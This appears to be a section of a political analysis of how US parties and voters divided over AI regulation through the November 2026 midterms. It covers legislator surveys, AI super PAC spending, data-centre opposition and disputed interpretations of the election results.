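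Vice President JD Vance redefined the problem nationally at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. His definition makes lost growth the main danger instead of harm, and Republicans have a more familiar position on growth. But it had not won over most of his party by June 2026, when most Republicans polled still chose safety review over "AI opportunity".

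In the legislators' survey, the parties differed over policy tools. Asked to choose a style of regulation, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government rules, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) wanted less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. The 29-point gap between the parties on formal rules has a margin of error of about 17 points because the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, but it is similar to the 32-point gap among local officials in 2022.

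In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants about AI analysis of their video interviews and get their consent. When a 2021 amendment also required companies to report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement, in which some legislators who support mild rules reject stronger ones, a "pseudo-consensus".

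Navigator noted that Trump argued at his September 2026 summit that AI companies should "self-regulate". Only 8% of Republican legislators had chosen self-regulation five years earlier, and it leaves Democrats with little to compromise on. Most Republican voters in the June poll preferred standards that the government sets and checks. If the four-trigger account is right, Trump's position should divide politicians sooner than it divides voters.

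Who takes part in the debate can change a bill's politics even when the policy tool is strict. At Colorado's 2021 insurance hearings, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes. Republican legislators in the survey gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but both parties were equally willing to listen to academics about AI's ethical and security problems.

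But businesses sometimes support regulation. In Idaho, the bail insurance industry, which loses customers when courts release more people before trial, helped write the bill on risk-assessment software. Companies that stand to lose from AI can lead Republicans to support regulation.

The sides were even more unusual in Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in early 2026, when a technology company defended limits on AI and a Republican government resisted them. Anthropic infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even so, its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in the 2026 Axios Harris ranking, which placed it 15th and OpenAI 68th. The public may not have noticed the dispute. Or Anthropic may have avoided the distrust that Democrats felt toward other AI companies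 that seemed close to Trump, without losing many Republicans. The ranking is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The last trigger is the policy area in which an issue is placed. Legislators already disagreed about policing and defence, and they carried those disagreements over to AI. In the survey, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties were almost level on self-driving cars (28% and 31%). Sponsors can therefore improve a bill's chances by placing it in a more favourable policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the dispute was not only about crime.

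Local opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, has moved part of the AI debate into energy and environmental policy, where Democrats have an advantage. In the Annenberg survey, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area, though only 28% of Republicans supported them. The survey also found that 45% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties agreed on keeping AI under human control but disagreed about how much priority to give to limiting environmental harm. Voters who encounter AI mainly as a dispute over electricity or the climate are more likely to already have a party position to follow than those who encounter it as a question about testing models for cyberattacks.

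These applications show how the triggers might work but do not test them. With four possible triggers, one can explain nearly any partisan dispute afterwards. A test would be to predict which of several bills will divide the parties. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so their cases cannot show how often party conflict prevents a bill from passing, and the legislators in their study answered before AI was a major national issue.

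### Leaders taking sides, or a stable majority

The evidence that leaders are opening a gap is strongest on questions about the people in charge. Pew's two measures of confidence moved apart after the change of president, and the gap grew from 24 points to 65 when Annenberg mentioned Harris and Trump. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to follow their own party's leaders on polarized issues. If that happens with AI, the present gaps could widen, because many voters have not yet learned where their leaders stand.

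The *Trump and AI* survey of September 2026 suggests that many Republicans don't know Trump's position on AI. Asked whether he gave priority to innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were unsure, although he had spent months arguing against slowing down. While 77% of them approved of his job as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI. His position cannot have had its full effect on Republican opinion when more than half of the party's voters have missed or misread it. If they learn it, they may adopt it, or they may decide that he is wrong, since most of them put safety first in the same survey. Republican leaders are also split over state laws, which further weakens the signal to voters.

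The case for a stable majority is that opinion leans the same way in both parties. In 2026, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought that the government had done too little and that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. Support for the Maryland group's test has stayed above 75% in both parties since 2024. On this view, the parties differ in how urgent they find the problem and whom they trust with it, and such differences are common even on popular policies.

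Some of the Republican majorities are slim, though. The 53% who thought the government had done too little has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the 54% who thought AI was developing too fast is not much more secure. Another shift like the one Pew recorded in worry between 2023 and 2025 would put both below half. Republicans could then be satisfied with the government's record while still supporting required tests, and a politician who saw only their view of the government's record would conclude that they had turned against oversight.

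If distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI mostly reflects who governs, Democrats should regain confidence and Republicans lose it when the presidency next changes parties, the reverse of what happened after 2024. If voters are instead sorting into a party that fears AI and a party that welcomes it, the gap in worry should remain after that change. The Pew question on worry is the best one to watch because it mentions neither the government nor any company, and because Republicans were the more worried party under the last Democratic president.

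## The November 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first national elections where AI was a prominent issue. Unlike poll respondents, voters who choose a candidate for her position on AI also have to accept her views on prices, abortion and immigration, so the elections could have shown how many people want oversight enough to change their vote. But few candidates campaigned on AI safety, and the groups that spent the most to shape AI policy mostly ran advertisements about other subjects. Voters heard far more about data centres, which are also the subject of most of the evidence on how AI affected their choices.

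### AI companies' money on both sides

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of that money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

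Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money would not be used on elections. That condition is weaker than it sounds, because a gift that pays for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. (The polling firm Public First, which conducts surveys for Politico, is a separate organisation.)

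In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Meta was also funding super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on the race of one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman, was running for the Democratic nomination in a safe Manhattan district. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of advanced AI models. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost the nomination to Micah Lasher.

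After that the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank on 26 October but had spent $7.4 million on the general election. By comparison, Elon Musk gave more than $400 million during the campaign, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026).

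### Advertisements that left out AI

The Bores primary was unusual because both sides' advertisements discussed AI regulation. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Advertisements for him praised his law as a check on dangerous AI and big technology companies.

Elsewhere the networks mostly avoided the subject. Curi reported that their television and digital advertisements in nearly 50 races "largely avoided the very issue they're trying to influence". Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised that their candidates would fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their own industries. Both camps evidently thought that AI policy was a poor way to win votes,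 even though polls showed majority support for one camp's position. A group can also gain influence without persuading anyone about AI, because legislators know which groups spent money to help elect them.

Some smaller groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, criticized Republicans' record on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

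Democratic candidates talked about the technology industry far more than in earlier elections, but usually in connection with electricity bills and political corruption. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found such messages in paid advertising in 136 races for Congress and governor. It found only two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. The most common messages linked data centres to the cost of living or "pay-to-play" politics. Warnings about the dangers of AI were among the rarer messages, as were complaints about AI systems that deny health insurance claims.

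The election results are hard to interpret as a judgment on AI safety oversight. Majority support in polls can turn into votes only if candidates disagree about the issue and voters hear about the disagreement, and in most districts neither happened.

Michigan came closest to an exception. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won the Senate race there, wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and he called AI the most important issue of the campaign. But he tied AI to jobs and affordability, and Democrats with much more ordinary platforms won Senate seats in Ohio, Iowa, Maine and Kansas the same night.

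### How much the national swing explains

According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. The party won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other race that was competitive in the general election. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator, part of it before her party's runoff. Annie Andrews, her Democratic opponent, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The industry's support may not explain Graham's defeat, because Republicans without a comparable sum from AI companies also lost in states that their party had held for decades.

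A fairer test compares candidates of the same party. The table covers 11 competitive races in which AI groups spent money, but it is not exhaustive. The results come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The table counts a candidate as helped if an AI group supported her or attacked her opponent, including in a primary.

| AI group | Republicans it helped | Democrats it helped |
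|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Public First | 1 of 3 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | 0 of 4 won | None |
| Guardrails Alliance | None | 1 of 1 won |
| Total | 1 of 10 won | 3 of 3 won |

The candidate's party predicted these results almost perfectly, while the funding group's views on AI did not predict them. Democrats ran in ten of the 11 races and won all ten. The only successful Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, faced an independent. In Florida's 25th District, the industry group Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety group Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican. Eleven races are too few to rule out a small effect of AI money or AI positions, but the national swing is enough to explain the industry's losses.

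White's own headline figures have the same problem. She counted 12 competitive races that had been decided by the next morning and in which cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money. The groups' side lost nine, and all nine losers were Republicans. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 races, but more than $64 million of that was the cryptocurrency industry's money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

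Win rates that mix safe and competitive seats are even less informative. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that this figure was high because Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can therefore raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

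Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won (59%). Someone guessing 17 winners by coin toss would get at least ten right nearly one time in three. The figure can't show that supporting AI safety helped unless safe and competitive seats are separated for each party.

Counting only November results understates what the industry's spending achieved. Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout in her Republican primary in North Carolina, and Public First helped Rhett Marques in his in Alabama. Both won their primaries but later lost to Democrats. White's *Election results* scored the primary spending of cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that they got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats. Many of those primaries probably had a clear favourite too, but party loyalty can't decide a primary, so a few million dollars can determine the nominee.

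### Data centres, the part of AI that voters can see

Data centres use a lot of electricity and often water, and people who have never thought about model testing can object to one at a planning meeting. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, found that campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres. Democrats spent $234 million and Republicans $71 million, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The total includes advertisements that mentioned data centres only in passing, but it is still about four times what AI super PACs spent on everything.

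Some Republicans also sought limits on data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported in August that candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be a global centre for AI, paused their construction during the campaign, according to PBS News. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising household bills, but it did not pass. Abbott and Husted both lost their races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats who had taken hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

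The parties' voters still differ on data centres. In a July poll, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed having one within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. That 20-point gap is wider than any on the eight main oversight questions in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

The same June survey included three forced choices about data centres, which help to explain how the issue relates to oversight:

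| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. The margin of error for that change is less than 6 points, even after allowing for the survey's heavy weighting. The drop is not strictly a framing effect, since the policy changed too.

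The guardrails included safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but nothing about electricity prices, water or noise. Some of the people who opposed a data centre may therefore really have been objecting to unregulated AI or to the loss of jobs. Or respondents may like a middle option between banning something and allowing it without rules, whatever the rules say. The institute could have tested these explanations by offering some respondents guardrails on AI and others a guarantee about their electricity bills.

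The party gap also depended on the options offered. When the alternative had no AI-specific rules, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans preferred a ban, a gap of 14 points with a margin of error of about 10. When the only options were guardrails and no rules, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans chose guardrails. The institute says these last figures show that majorities of both parties accept a local data centre with guardrails, which is misleading because respondents could not reject the data centre in that question. When they could, only 47% of all voters accepted one with guardrails.

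Other information moves opinion on data centres too. In a June poll by the Rainey Center, a policy research organisation, net support rose by 31 points after voters read that modern data centres recycle their water. Voters saw no opposing argument, so the effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign. But it is much larger than the effects of general messages on support for AI regulation in the academic experiments, perhaps because the water message addressed a specific objection that people already had.

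Lawmakers also divide by party more on data centres than on safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) drew on the magazine's scorecard, which rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

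The scores may overstate agreement on AI safety. Congress has held few votes on the subject, so the scores presumably rest largely on politicians' statements, which can be vague about whether testing should be compulsory. With data centres, politicians have to take sides on tax breaks, permits and power lines.

Newsweek also reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the members most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. That does not follow without knowing the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 85% of them were boosters, about 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters by chance. The Senate figures support the claim even less, because only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, which is 40% rather than the 60% Newsweek reported.

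### How many voters weighed AI

The evidence on vote choice mostly concerns data centres, and the results depend heavily on what pollsters asked. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In the exit polls, a majority called data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be true, since a voter can have many major factors but only one top issue, and people are reluctant to call a subject unimportant when it has been in the news for months.

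As a rough estimate, if the 3% of voters who ranked data centres first would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, and the issue led 80% of them to vote Democratic, it would have added 1.8 points to the Democratic margin. That is well short of the 4.4 points by which Graham lost in South Carolina. The effect would be larger if the issue also influenced people who ranked it second or third, as the exit polls suggest. Reason argued that anger about data centres fed a wider anger about prices, which a question about the single most important issue would miss.

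CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic is weaker evidence that the issue changed votes than it seems, because Democrats were more opposed to begin with and won the election comfortably anyway. The Republican vote is more informative, because few Republicans changed their vote over data centres even though these could be built near their homes and raise their bills. AI safety testing is more abstract and candidates hardly mentioned it, so it probably changed even fewer votes.

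Opposition to data centres did much better when it was on the ballot by itself. In 41 local measures, voters could approve bans, pauses or stricter zoning without choosing a party, and opponents won 39 of them by Reason's count and 40 by Stan's. The measures were presumably held where opposition was already strong, so they do not represent the country. Still, they suggest that a majority can really hold a view that has almost no effect on who wins a seat in Congress. If a state held a referendum on mandatory safety tests for advanced AI, the polls would predict the result better than they predicted the midterms.

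Campaigners disagree about whether the data centre message helped Democrats. Just before the election, Tech Oversight argued that more than 130 campaigns must have had good evidence that the message worked, because campaigns test their messages before spending heavily on them. But operatives from both parties told the New York Post that it was performing poorly, and Reason reported that Democrats who led with data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to set themselves apart on the issue. Democrats may also have used the message more in harder districts, in which case the comparison does not isolate its effect.

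A post-election survey by Hart Research for Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group, was more favourable to Democrats, giving them a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground districts. Climate Power reported that neither party had had an edge in August, and the Rainey Center had found a tie in June, at 38% for each party. The advantage may therefore be new, and the advertising, in which Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, could have created it. However, this was an advocacy poll taken after a landslide, when people tend to think better of the winners. The lead is also specific to data centres, and most polls before the election found the parties much closer on AI as a whole.

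### What each side claims

After the New York primary, supporters of AI regulation pointed out that the winner, Lasher, agreed with them. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told a reporter, in an article reposted by Encode, which campaigns for AI rules.

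Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores and show other legislators that writing an AI law could hurt them politically, and Bores lost. But both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act, so the result did not give the group a congressman who opposes such laws or show that voters oppose them.

In November the positions were reversed. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. By that standard Public First also suffered a blow, because the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama lost. In *The pro-human movement is winning*, Kleinman (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for limits on advanced AI, interpreted the Senate results as a victory for his side. Industry figures had fewer successes to point to. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not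 working. He may be right, but the money went largely to safe seats and to advertisements about other subjects, so its failure is not evidence that voters rejected the industry's arguments.

Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should turn Trump's September accord with AI companies into law before 2028. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate his party's weakness, but the exit polls and advertising data point to losses on data centres and the cost of living, and none of them shows that Republicans lost votes over safety. His proposal would bring the party closer to its own voters, most of whom preferred standards that the government sets and checks, but it probably wouldn't win back many people angry about their electricity bills.
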